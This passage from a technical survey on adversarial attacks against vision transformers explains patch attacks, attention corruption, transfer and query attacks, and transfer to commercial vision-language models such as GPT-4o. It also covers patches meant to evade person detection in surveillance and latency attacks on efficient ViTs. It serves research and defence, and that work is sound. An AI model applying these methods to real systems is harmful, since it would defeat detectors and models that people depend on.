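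Patch-Fool's attention term has the same problem because it adds up weights after softmax. Attention-Fool, the attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, works with the logits instead. For one head in one layer, its loss is the average logit that all the queries give to the adversarial patch's key:

L = (1/n) Σⱼ B(j, i*)

The logit B(j, i*) is the scaled dot product of query j with key i*, the key of the token under the adversarial patch. If this logit rises by 1, its contribution to the sum rises by 1, whether its current attention weight is 0.5% or 50%, so the attack has a useful gradient from the start.

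The attack combines the losses from all heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, which favors a large effect in a few heads over a small effect in many. It also divides the queries and keys in each head by their average length, so that heads with large queries and keys don't dominate the loss. Without this step, the attack fails almost completely. Another version includes only the class token's query in the loss, since the model's prediction is computed from that token.

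Lovisotto and colleagues show that one key can easily attract nearly every query in a head if the queries lie close together in one region and the keys in another. Moving a single key toward the queries then raises its dot product with all of them at once. If queries and keys were mixed together, moving a key closer to some queries would move it away from others.

They studied this with artificial tokens and let the attacker change one of them. The attacker aimed to make at least 95% of the queries give that token at least 99% of their attention. The change needed was smaller when the weight matrices were larger, the vectors were longer, or the average input was further from zero. Trained ViTs have these properties. For instance, the combined query and key matrix in ViT-B's first layer could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 before training and 61 afterward.

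Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack by placing a 16 by 16 pixel adversarial patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, where it exactly covers one image patch. The adversarial patch fills 0.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image and 0.17% of a 384 by 384 pixel image. The table shows robust accuracy after 250 steps. With momentum, each step also keeps some of the previous direction. The attention loss is the class-token version.

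| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | With momentum and attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 55.1% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

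Accuracy fell to 0% only for the two smallest models, and for ViT-T it did so without the attention loss. For the other models, adding momentum lowered accuracy more than adding the attention loss afterward. The attention loss had the clearest effect on ViT-B with large images, where it removed most of the accuracy that remained after momentum. The DeiT-B models resisted it much better than the ViT-B models, although they share an architecture and differ mainly in training. This again suggests that the training recipe matters as well as the attention mechanism.

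Lovisotto and colleagues also ran Patch-Fool's loss in the same setup. It left ViT-B at 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B at 52.9%, a weaker attack than PGD with momentum and no attention term. This supports their point about softmax, but it tests only the loss, not the whole attack, because they fixed the patch location and replaced Patch-Fool's optimizer.

How the ViTs compare with the CNN depends on where the adversarial patch is placed. When it was in the corner, all the ViTs did worse than ResNet-50. When it was in the center of the image, where the main object usually is, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while the ViTs' accuracy changed little. DeiT-B with large images kept 42% to 49%, depending on the loss, and so did better than the CNN, though the comparison somewhat favors DeiT-B because the patch covered a smaller share of its image. The ViTs' lack of sensitivity to location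 still fits the attention-based explanation, since every token in a ViT can attend to every other from the first layer. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Gu, Tresp and Qin had meanwhile shown that even an ordinary adversarial patch can draw the model's attention.

An adversarial patch can also affect objects that it doesn't touch. Lovisotto and colleagues showed this on DETR, a transformer that detects objects. DETR passes the image through a CNN and treats each position in the resulting grid as a token. A transformer encoder relates these tokens to one another, and a decoder then produces boxes and labels. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately.

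Lovisotto and colleagues tested an adversarial patch on 100 images, placing it near the corner and covering less than 0.64% of the image. An attack that used only the ordinary loss lowered the mAP of one version of DETR from 54.4 to 31.8. An attack that used only the attention in the first encoder layer, ignoring the model's output, lowered it to 2.1. They excluded boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so these scores measure detection elsewhere in the image. A version with a smaller CNN was less vulnerable, with an mAP of 21.0 under the strongest attack.

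### Softmax underflow and position embeddings

Attention-Fool describes the gradient through the attention weights as small but present. Rounding can also make it vanish completely. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, point out that the softmax in every attention block can underflow, meaning that a number too small for the computer to store becomes zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose logit is about 104 below the largest gets a weight of exactly zero. The gradient through that weight is then also zero, so it gives PGD no reason to raise the logit, even though raising it far enough would have an effect. This is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because the attack lacks a useful gradient. Croce and Hein had described a similar failure in the loss at the end of a network, but in a ViT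 it can occur in every layer.

Jain and Dutta's remedy is Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS), which adjusts the factors that scale the logits before softmax. Dividing the logits by a larger number narrows the gaps between them. A gap of 120 gives a weight of zero, but a gap of 60 gives a weight of about 10⁻²⁶, which still has a gradient. Jain and Dutta report that AAS made a strong existing attack on ViT-B/16 more effective by up to 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. When they used it during adversarial training, it improved on existing methods by 1.3% to 3.5% on CIFAR-10.

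These gains are modest, which suggests that underflow hid only a small part of the weakness in the models they tested. Jain and Dutta adjust the scaling factors on training data and fix them before the attack, so the attacker faces a slightly changed model. A lower robust accuracy applies to the original model only if the same adversarial images fool it too.

Attackers can also distort a ViT's position embeddings, as PE-Attack does. In principle this could do severe damage, because the model relies on these embeddings for the order of the image patches. The embeddings are stored in the model and are the same for every image, so how realistic the threat is depends on how the attacker gains access to them.

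An attacker who controls only the pixels can partly imitate a distortion of the position embedding. The model computes a token as Ex + p, where x is the image patch, E the embedding matrix and p the position embedding. Adding a vector Δ to p has the same effect as changing the pixels by E⁻¹Δ, if E has an inverse. But the required change may far exceed the perturbation budget or produce invalid colors. A defense's success against an attacker who edits p directly is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against one who submits images.

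A theoretical result offers limited support for the idea that position embeddings add risk. He (2025), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, derived bounds on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error on training data and on new data. Trainable position information widened the gap, and more so under attack. However, the analysis covers a single-layer Transformer that performs regression, and it hasn't been extended to image classifiers with a dozen layers.

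### From digital patches to printed ones

Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool require more control than an attacker has with a printed sticker. The attacker knows the exact image in advance, computes a new adversarial patch for it, and aligns that patch with the model's grid to the pixel. Fu and colleagues found that an adversarial patch made for the center of an image still worked when they moved it to neighboring image patches, but worked poorly farther away. A sticker or a printed shirt has to work in many scenes, from different distances and angles, and in changing light.

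Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, designed adversarial patches for such conditions, with border control and surveillance in mind. They optimized each patch over thousands of images while randomly rotating, resizing, shearing and brightening it, so that it didn't depend on one view. They also added distortions that resemble creases in clothing. Another loss term kept the pattern close to an ordinary picture to make it less conspicuous.

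Cools and colleagues tested four ViT-B/16 models that they had adapted to decide whether an image shows a person. The attack success rate was the share of images of people that the model labeled as containing no person. It was 99.97% for a model pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images, and 65.17% for one pretrained with its successor, DINOv3. For two models pretrained on labeled images, it was 66.40% and 40.04%. The model with the 40.04% rate was pretrained on the larger dataset of the two, which the researchers take as a sign that broader pretraining helps. That is plausible, but with one model of each kind it's hard to separate the effect of the data from other differences.

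These figures don't establish how well the attack would work in the real world. Cools and colleagues inserted the patches digitally and left printed tests to future work. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image, compared with 0.5% for Patch-Fool. A plain gray square of that size might hide enough of a person to cause many errors, and the experiment had no plain or random patch for comparison. The success rate also includes people the model would have missed anyway. This matters most for the DINOv3 model, which recognized only 69% of the people in an earlier test without an attack.

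Printed attacks have worked on other image models, including the stickers on road signs and the eyeglass frames in NIST's taxonomy, and nothing about a ViT obviously prevents them. But the near-zero accuracies for small adversarial patches come from digital tests with perfect alignment, so they are better read as a worst case than as a prediction of how well a printed sticker would work.

### Slight changes that disrupt attention

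Attacks on attention don't need a visible patch. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked detection transformers with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. Their attack disturbs the attention between the image's own tokens, whereas Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool draw attention toward a token that the attacker controls.

The attack first runs the detector on the clean image and notes which tokens lie inside the predicted boxes. For each of these tokens, it takes the row of attention logits in the encoder and computes a corrupted version to use as a target. PGD then changes the pixels over ten steps to bring the actual logits as close as possible to the target. The loss doesn't include the detector's output.

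Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of target. Suppose a token's logits for three others are 4, 1 and 0:

- Dispersion makes all logits equal, giving 0, 0 and 0.
- Re-ranking reverses their order, giving 0, 3 and 4.
- Permutation shuffles them, for example to 0, 4 and 1.
- Peak suppression moves the highest value to the least attended token and flattens the rest, giving 0, 0 and 4.

On the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard detection dataset, dispersion lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 from 42.1 to 0.97. With the other three targets, mAP fell to between 1.28 and 2.58. Random noise with the same budget only lowered it to 39.9, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the drop. AFOG, a 2025 attack on the detector's output, lowered mAP to 4.1 with the same budget and number of steps.

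The experiment also separately tests the argument about softmax. When Jayasundara and colleagues applied the dispersion target to the attention weights instead of the logits, mAP fell only to 7.96. The difference was similar with re-ranking, at 1.28 for logits and 7.45 for weights. Lovisotto and colleagues' advice to attack before softmax therefore holds for both adversarial patches and slight changes across the whole image.

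Many newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads from only its own small set of locations. This blocks the simplest form of Attention-Fool because no single key is available to all queries. According to Jayasundara and colleagues, another group got around this in 2025 by using one adversarial patch to redirect nearby queries to a second, which carries the harmful content. The attack by Jayasundara and colleagues does not need this pairing because it only changes how a query weights the locations it reads. On DINO, a large detector unrelated to the pretraining method of the same name, this re-ranking lowered mAP from 56.8 to 1.44, while AFOG lowered it to 7.3.

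The attack does not always beat AFOG by so much. With dispersion as the target on six versions of DINO, it was clearly stronger on some, slightly stronger on the largest (11.56 to AFOG's 12.2), and slightly weaker on one. The best target also differs between detectors, so an attacker would have to try several.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, because four very different corruptions all work. Their results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The attack can alter the attention logits only by changing the image, which also alters the features from which the encoder computes its values, and some of the damage may come from those features. Swapping the corrupted attention weights into an otherwise clean run of the detector would show how much damage they cause on their own.

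## Black-box attacks: transfer from a surrogate model and search by queries

Patch-Fool, Attention-Fool and the other white-box attacks compute gradients from the victim model's weights. An attacker without access to those weights has to use a surrogate model or query the victim model.

Transfer and query attacks belong to different threat models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) strictly defines a transfer attacker as one who knows everything about one or more surrogates and sends the victim no queries while creating the adversarial example. The victim receives only the finished image, so its operator can't notice the preparation, but the attacker doesn't learn whether the attack works until they use it.

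A query attacker repeatedly sends inputs to the victim model. Score-based attacks use the model's score for every class, while decision-based attacks use only the predicted label.

### Transfer between CNNs and ViTs

In an early comparison, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) found that adversarial examples often fail to transfer between ViTs and CNNs. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked one model and counted how often the other misclassified the results. Using only correctly classified images keeps ordinary mistakes out of the success rate. They tried three attacks on each pair and reported the one that transferred best.

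Their perturbation budget on ImageNet was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16/255. Most transfer studies use this budget, which is four times the 4/255 common in tests of robust accuracy. With white-box access, PGD at this budget reduced the accuracy of every ImageNet model they tested to 0%. The table shows how often attacks with the same budget succeeded without access to the victim. BiT is a CNN about the size of ResNet-50, pretrained on a larger dataset.

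| Surrogate | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |

Transfer is strong between the two ViTs and between the two ResNets, but much weaker across architectures. ViT-B/16 is a better surrogate for ResNet-50 than ResNet-50 is for ViT-B/16. Transfer can also be weak between models that share an architecture. Adversarial examples from a ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images fooled ViT-B/16 only 28.0% of the time.

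Because attacks transfer weakly between ViTs and CNNs, a defender could keep one of each and choose between them at random for each image. Suppose an attack always fools the ViT and transfers to the CNN 26.3% of the time, the rate Mahmood and colleagues measured for one pair. The attacker then succeeds on (100% + 26.3%) / 2, or about 63% of images, and robust accuracy appears to rise from zero to 37%.

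This calculation assumes that the attacker targets only the ViT. To show the flaw, Mahmood and colleagues built the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA), which follows a blend of both models' gradients:

G = α₁ ∇L_CNN + α₂ φ ⊙ ∇L_ViT

The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the models, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The map φ estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the ViT's output. To compute it, SAGA first averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, because every layer also passes its tokens on directly. It then multiplies the averaged matrices from all the layers together and multiplies the result by the image. SAGA succeeded against pairs of one ViT and one BiT model on 74.0% of images from CIFAR-10, 84.4% from CIFAR-100 and 91.8% from ImageNet.

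SAGA needs the weights of both models. Mahmood and colleagues found that the random pair did far better than a single model against black-box attackers. Against RayS, a decision-based attack, with 10,000 queries allowed per image, the pair raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet. They also tried a hybrid attack on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker uses the victim model to label the whole training set, trains a surrogate on those labels and transfers adversarial examples from it. The pair kept 57% robust accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model.

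Some of the gain against RayS may come from randomness, because the same image can get different labels on different queries, which misleads the search. An attacker could counter this by repeating each query and taking the most common label. The pair's resistance to transfer is also less certain. Mahmood and colleagues argue that SAGA wouldn't work without the victim models' weights, but an attacker could run it on their own ViT and CNN. Whether the result would fool the victims depends on how well the ViT and CNN parts of the attack each transfer, and later attacks transfer considerably better.

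### Three ways to reduce overfitting

An attack can overfit its surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data, by finding changes that exploit the details of that model and have little effect on others. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a ViT as the victim. The single-step fast gradient sign method fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and the ViT on 11.9%. Ten smaller steps fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but the ViT on 7.5%.

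Momentum partly solves this problem by smoothing out directions that appear only briefly. It raised the rate on the ViT to 14.5%, and most later methods build on it.

Many other techniques for improving transfer rely on properties of CNNs. One averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, because CNNs respond similarly to an object wherever it appears. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this technique with ViT surrogates and found that it did worse on most ViTs than a plain iterative attack. The paper instead proposes a method designed around attention and image patches.

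**PNA-PatchOut** combines two changes. The first, Pay No Attention (PNA), removes the gradient through the attention weights, which Lovisotto and colleagues found too weak for a white-box attack and tried to strengthen. The attack runs the surrogate normally but treats the attention weights as constants when it computes gradients, so ∂(AV) becomes A(∂V). Wei and colleagues reason that attention patterns are highly specific to each model, while token features are more widely shared.

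The second change, PatchOut, attacks a random 130 of the 196 image patches at each step. Over ten steps, it attacks each patch six or seven times on average, each time with a different set of other patches, so the perturbation can't depend on one exact combination of changes across the whole image. Wei and colleagues also add a loss term that rewards a larger ℓ2 norm, which encourages the attack to use more of its ℓ∞ budget.

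They tested each part separately on 2,000 images, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and other ViTs as victims. The average success rate was 27.0% with none of the parts, 34.9% with PatchOut, 37.8% with the norm term and 42.5% with PNA. All three together reached 59.2%. The norm term, which simply encourages a larger change, helped more than PatchOut.

Deleting such a small part of the gradient helps a surprising amount, possibly because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's final gradient. If the larger terms nearly cancel for some pixel, a small term can determine whether the attack raises or lowers that pixel's value.

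Across four surrogates, PNA-PatchOut fooled ViTs on 58.7% of images and ordinary CNNs on 42.6%. Momentum alone reached 49.1% and 35.6%. On adversarially trained CNNs, the two methods were almost equal at 22.4% and 21.5%, but combining them raised the rate to 30.1%.

**Token Gradient Regularization (TGR)** removes extreme values from the attention gradient but keeps most of it. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that overfitting comes from a few tokens whose gradients are far from the rest. These extreme gradients tend to reflect features peculiar to the surrogate and can dominate the attack's direction.

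TGR edits the gradients as they pass backward through each layer. For every channel of the queries, keys and values, it finds the tokens with the highest and lowest gradients and sets those gradients to zero. It does the same in the small network that follows attention. In the attention map, where each entry connects two tokens, it zeroes the gradients in the whole row and column of each extreme entry. TGR also multiplies the gradients by 0.25 in the attention map and the small network, and by 0.75 in the queries, keys and values.

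Zhang and colleagues report that the gradients inside ViT-B/16 had an average variance of 38.7 under the momentum attack and 4.4 under TGR. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because multiplying gradients by 0.25 cuts their variance to a sixteenth even if the extremes remain. A test that varied the number of deleted tokens is more convincing. Transfer improved when TGR deleted one token at each extreme instead of none, and declined when it deleted more than three.

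Most of the benefit came from regularizing the attention map. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, this alone raised average success on ViTs from 56.2% to 67.4%, while regularizing only the small network raised it to 57.3%. Regularizing all components raised it to 73.6%. These averages include the surrogate, which both the momentum attack and TGR fooled on every image. On the seven other ViTs, the momentum attack averaged 49.9%, PNA 62.8% and TGR 69.8%.

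The choice of surrogate can matter more than the method. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, TGR's average success rate against four ordinary CNNs was 42.7%, about 14 points higher than the momentum attack's. With PiT-B as the surrogate, TGR's average rose to 68.0%. PiT is a ViT that reduces its grid of tokens in stages, as CNNs do with their internal features, which may explain why its weaknesses resemble theirs.

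**Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR)** changes what the surrogate computes, while PNA and TGR change only the gradients. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, began by removing a few attention blocks at random and found that transfer improved. They took this as a sign that some attention maps are redundant and encourage overfitting. Removing a block loses all its information, however, so FPR randomizes some of the maps instead:

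A′ = softmax(A ⊙ M)

Each entry of M is a random number between 1 − d and 1 + d. For ViT-B, d is 25 and the attack randomizes five of the twelve layers. A token with half the attention then gets a new logit anywhere between −12 and 13. If the other 196 tokens have logits near zero, that token's new share of attention can range from almost nothing to more than 99.9%. The attack therefore uses a different version of the surrogate at each step, and a perturbation has to work on many versions.

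The randomization also weakens the gradient through attention, because it pushes attention weights toward zero or one, where softmax is almost flat. Ren and colleagues present this weakening as a gentler form of PNA. But the gradient doesn't vanish entirely, because the calculation also multiplies it by the entries of M, which can be as large as 26.

FPR's other component addresses a different source of overfitting. Ren and colleagues argue that an attack usually gets stuck near a poor local solution, where the surrogate's tokens carry misleading information. FPR therefore mixes each layer's output with its outputs from earlier steps of the attack:

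Êₜ = ηÊₜ₋₁ + sEₜ

Here Eₜ is the layer's ordinary output at step t. The method applies momentum to tokens instead of gradients. For ViT-B, η is 0.3 and s is 0.8, so the current output has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.072.

Ren and colleagues report that FPR beat the best earlier method of modifying a surrogate by up to 7.0% on average. They chose the layers and settings separately for each surrogate. An attacker who can't test the victim would have to tune these on other models.

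### A benchmark of more than 100 attacks

Researchers often compare a new attack with weak or differently configured ones. To address this, Wang and colleagues collected more than 100 transfer attacks and ran them under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ten steps for untargeted attacks. The undefended victim models were four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Of the five defended systems, one was adversarially trained, one used randomized smoothing, and three cleaned the image before classifying it (HGD, NRP and DiffPure).

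The table gives success rates for several attacks. An asterisk marks the surrogate, and the last column is the average success rate over the seven other undefended models.

| Attack | Surrogate | ViT | Swin | ResNet-50 | Seven other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | ResNet-50 | 14.5% | 28.1% | 99.9%* | 34.3% |
| DRA | ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.3%* | 88.2% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 96.3% | 99.8%* | 96.5% |
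| PNA-PatchOut | ViT | 95.3%* | 64.2% | 47.3% | 58.8% |
| TGR | ViT | 99.8%* | 75.1% | 57.9% | 68.8% |
| FPR | ViT | 99.5%* | 71.0% | 56.6% | 69.3% |
| LL2S | ViT | 99.3%* | 92.7% | 76.8% | 85.0% |

FPR and TGR were nearly tied overall. FPR did better on three of the four CNNs, by 9.5 points on Inception-v3, but TGR did better on all three other transformers. LL2S (2025) beat both by a wide margin. It also exploits redundancy in the surrogate, for instance by making attention sparse and shuffling the heads.

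The results from ResNet-50 show that how well adversarial examples transfer between CNNs and ViTs depends heavily on the attack. Before attacking, DRA fine-tunes the surrogate to classify images correctly and to have gradients that match how the probability of an image changes under the real distribution of its class. Following those gradients should make the image less typical of its class, so other models are likely to misclassify it too.

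OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations and leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. In effect, the attack averages over a large family of slightly different surrogates. It reached a 90.6% success rate on ViT using only a CNN as the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues proposed a defense that chooses randomly between a ViT and a CNN. This offers little protection if one adversarial example fools both, so the defense would need to be retested against attacks like OPS.

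The untargeted attacks in the table each take ten steps, but they use different amounts of computation because one step can require a single gradient or many. Wang and colleagues note that many recent methods get their results by using more computation, and recommend that researchers report how much they use. They also found that several newer attacks did worse than a variance-reduction method from 2021. They advise saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since a real attacker usually has to submit such a file.

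### Natural errors and inflated averages

The benchmark's published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate. Excluding the surrogate, ResNet-50, lowers the momentum attack's average from 38.3% to 33.1%. The drop is smaller for attacks that transfer well, so the published averages understate the differences between methods.

A larger problem with the results for defended models is that Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, even if the model would have misclassified the original. The plain ten-step attack from ResNet-50 scored 39.7% on the adversarially trained model and only 7.5% on the undefended ViT. The defended model probably scored higher because adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images, so it makes many mistakes without any attack.

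The benchmark doesn't list clean accuracy, but the lowest attack scores give a rough idea of it. No untargeted attack scored below 38.4% on the adversarially trained model or below 26.2% on the smoothed one. If 38.4% were all natural error, TGR's score of 45.4% would mean that it fooled only about 11% of the images that the model normally classifies correctly, and DRA's 70.8% would mean about 53%. DRA is therefore a real threat to this defense, but most of TGR's score may come from images that the model would misclassify without any attack.

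Natural mistakes inflate targeted success rates less than untargeted ones, because they rarely match the class the attacker chose. L2T, which searches for the best combination of image transformations, reached the chosen class on 41.5% of images for ViT and 84.3% for Swin, but only 0.2% for the adversarially trained model. OPS reached it on 45.2% for that model and only 13.0% for ViT. The OPS result shows that the defended model can be vulnerable to transfer, but the untargeted scores overstate how often.

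Natural error is probably a smaller concern for DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. The plain attack scored 8.7% against DiffPure, so the defense's natural error rate is unlikely to be much higher. OPS scored 88.9% against it.

### Several surrogates, and changes in a latent space

An attacker can also reduce overfitting by attacking several surrogates at once. The simplest ensemble attack averages their outputs or losses. In the benchmark, a basic ensemble of the four CNNs fooled ViT on 32.2% of images, compared with 14.5% for a momentum attack using ResNet-50 alone. The ensemble fooled the four transformers on an average of 54.4% of images.

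Wang and colleagues' results for transfer to transformers don't support their conclusion that equal weighting is inferior to methods that adjust the surrogates' weights or reconcile their gradients. Three of the four methods they cite averaged between 54.1% and 55.3%, about the same as equal weighting, and the fourth averaged 39.7%. MBA, which fine-tunes a surrogate once and then samples many plausible versions of its parameters, gave the largest improvement, averaging 71.0%. This suggests that varied surrogates help more than carefully chosen weights.

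*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) modifies each surrogate in an ensemble of ViTs and measures how well its adversarial examples transfer to the others, which stand in for the unknown victim. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu et al., 2025) instead strengthens the gradient information that surrogates share and gives less weight to gradients that reflect one model's peculiarities.

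*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) adjusts an image's latent representation, a compressed code from which a generative model can reconstruct the image, rather than adjusting pixels directly. The attack's average success rate was 89.9% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 92.4% with ResNet-152 and 98.4% with VGG-16. With ResNet-50, this was 6.5 points higher than the strongest rival in the study, and the largest gains were on transformers.

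All three surrogates are also among the victims, so these averages may be somewhat higher than the rate on unfamiliar models. DiffAttack also relies on a generative model but transferred poorly in the same tests, so working in a latent space does not by itself ensure good transfer. *Latent Transfer Attack* attributes VGG-16's strength as a surrogate to its simpler and more generic features. An older and less accurate model can therefore be a more effective surrogate.

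### Searching with only the victim's labels

A query attacker avoids the risk of overfitting a surrogate but has to get enough information from a limited number of queries. Patch-wise Adversarial Removal (PAR), the only query attack in the ViT table of *Safety at Scale*, needs only the model's predicted labels. Shi, Han and colleagues designed it for attackers who have no surrogate and don't know the victim's patch size (*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, 2021).

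Attacks of this kind usually start with an image that contains so much random noise that the victim model misclassifies it, then remove as much noise as possible without restoring the correct label. The Boundary Attack, an early example, shrinks the noise across the whole image at once, so a step can fail if the noise in one region is essential, even when most of the remaining noise is unnecessary.

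Shi and colleagues define a region's sensitivity as the smallest fraction of its noise that must remain for the victim model to keep misclassifying the image. A sensitivity of 0 means the attacker can remove all of the region's noise, and 1 means any reduction restores the correct label. They measured the sensitivity of every image patch on a small ViT. It varied widely within the same image, and many patches had a sensitivity of 0.

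Measuring sensitivity precisely would take several queries per region. PAR asks a single question about each one:

1. Divide the image into large squares and calculate how much noise each contains.
2. Remove all the noise from the noisiest untested square, and query the victim.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the change. Otherwise, restore the noise and mark the square as sensitive.
4. When no squares are left to test, halve their width and repeat the process wherever noise remains.
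5. Stop at the query limit or at a minimum square size.

Suppose a 224-pixel image starts with 16 squares, each 56 pixels wide. The first round takes 16 queries. If the attack clears ten squares, the other six split into 24 smaller ones, which take 24 more queries. The two rounds take 40 queries in total, while testing every square of the smaller size from the start would have taken 64. In an example from Shi and colleagues, PAR and the Boundary Attack start from the same noise, and after 100 queries PAR has left much less of it than the Boundary Attack.

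PAR can also be run before another attack, which then tries to reduce the noise that PAR couldn't remove. The table shows the median ℓ2 size of the remaining noise for a small ViT with 16-pixel image patches. Both columns use the same total number of queries, and lower values are better for the attacker. The starting noise was 40.5, and PAR alone reduced it to 4.3.

| Attack | Alone | After PAR |
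|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| SurFree | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| CAB | 2.4 | 1.2 |

SurFree and CAB left less noise than PAR on a typical image, so PAR was more useful as a first stage than as a complete attack. But PAR was more consistent than CAB, which left so much noise on some images that its mean noise was 10.6, far above its median. PAR's mean was 7.5, and combining the two attacks lowered the mean to 3.5.

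PAR isn't specific to ViTs. On a ResNet-18 with smaller images, it roughly halved the noise left by the Boundary Attack, from 0.58 to 0.30, but barely changed SurFree's result. These distances don't show whether queries are more effective than transfer, because the two kinds of attack are measured differently. PAR's images always fool the victim, so the result is how much noise they need, while a transfer attack has a fixed noise budget and is measured by how often it succeeds.

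### From public image encoders to commercial models

Transfer attacks can also target vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many use a ViT trained by CLIP or a similar method to process images. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. Several of these encoders are public, so an attacker can use them as surrogates for a commercial model whose weights are secret. Wang and colleagues attribute transfer between vision-language models to the shared vector space that this training creates.

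*ADVEDM* (2025) tested such an attack in a study of models that control robots and other embodied agents. The attack was meant to change how a model perceives chosen objects while preserving the rest of the scene. The surrogates were three CLIP encoders and one from SigLIP, a related method. The attack ran for 30 steps with a budget of 16/255 on 100 COCO photographs, and the victims included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

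The two versions of the attack lost about 20% and 30% of their success compared with a gray-box setting, though *ADVEDM* describes the remaining effect as notable. The attack used CWA to find weaknesses common to the four encoders. In the benchmark, this ensemble method averaged only 39.7% on transformers, but its surrogates there were all CNNs, whereas the four here were ViTs. These may more closely resemble the image encoders inside the commercial models, but the developers haven't published enough about those encoders to settle this. Newer models have since replaced all three named victims, and the experiment can't show whether the same images would work on them.

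## Attacks on computing cost: making an efficient model do more work

Some attacks target a model's availability by making it use more energy or respond too late. They can succeed even if the model's answer stays correct. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which usually flood a server with requests. These attacks instead use a single ordinary-looking image to cause extra work inside the model. Limits on the number of requests often don't stop them, and a monitor that checks only accuracy may not detect them.

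A standard ViT performs the same number of operations on every image, so an attacker can't raise that number by changing pixels. Models that save computation on easy images are vulnerable.

### How efficient ViTs decide what to drop

Token pruning removes the less useful tokens partway through the model. For example, a ViT can often classify a bird against a clear sky using only the few image patches that the bird fills. Most attacks on pruning in ViTs target A-ViT, ATS and AdaViT.

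**A-ViT** lets each token stop at a different layer. Yin, Vahdat and colleagues (2021), in *A-ViT*, reserve the first entry of each token, t₀, for this decision. Each layer computes a halting score

h = σ(5t₀ − 10)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model adds up a token's scores from layer to layer and drops the token when the sum gets to just under 1. If t₀ stays at 1.83, each score is about 0.3 and the token stops after four layers. If t₀ is 1.41, each score is only 0.05 and the token survives all twelve. A small shift in one number can therefore triple the number of layers that process a token. During training, a penalty on late stopping teaches the model to drop tokens early. A-ViT let DeiT-S process 38% more images per second, and accuracy fell by only 0.3%.

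*Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers* (Fayyaz, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) presents **ATS**, which scores every token except the class token. ATS multiplies the class token's attention to each token by the length of that token's value vector, then scales the results to add up to 1. It lays these scores end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1 and keeps every token whose segment contains at least one of K evenly spaced points. Suppose K is 4 and four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Three of the points fall in the first segment and one in the third, so ATS keeps two tokens. If all four scores were 0.25, it would keep all four. ATS has no learned parameters, so it can be added to an existing model.

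**AdaViT** (2021) adds small, separate networks that learn which image patches, attention heads and whole blocks to use for each image.

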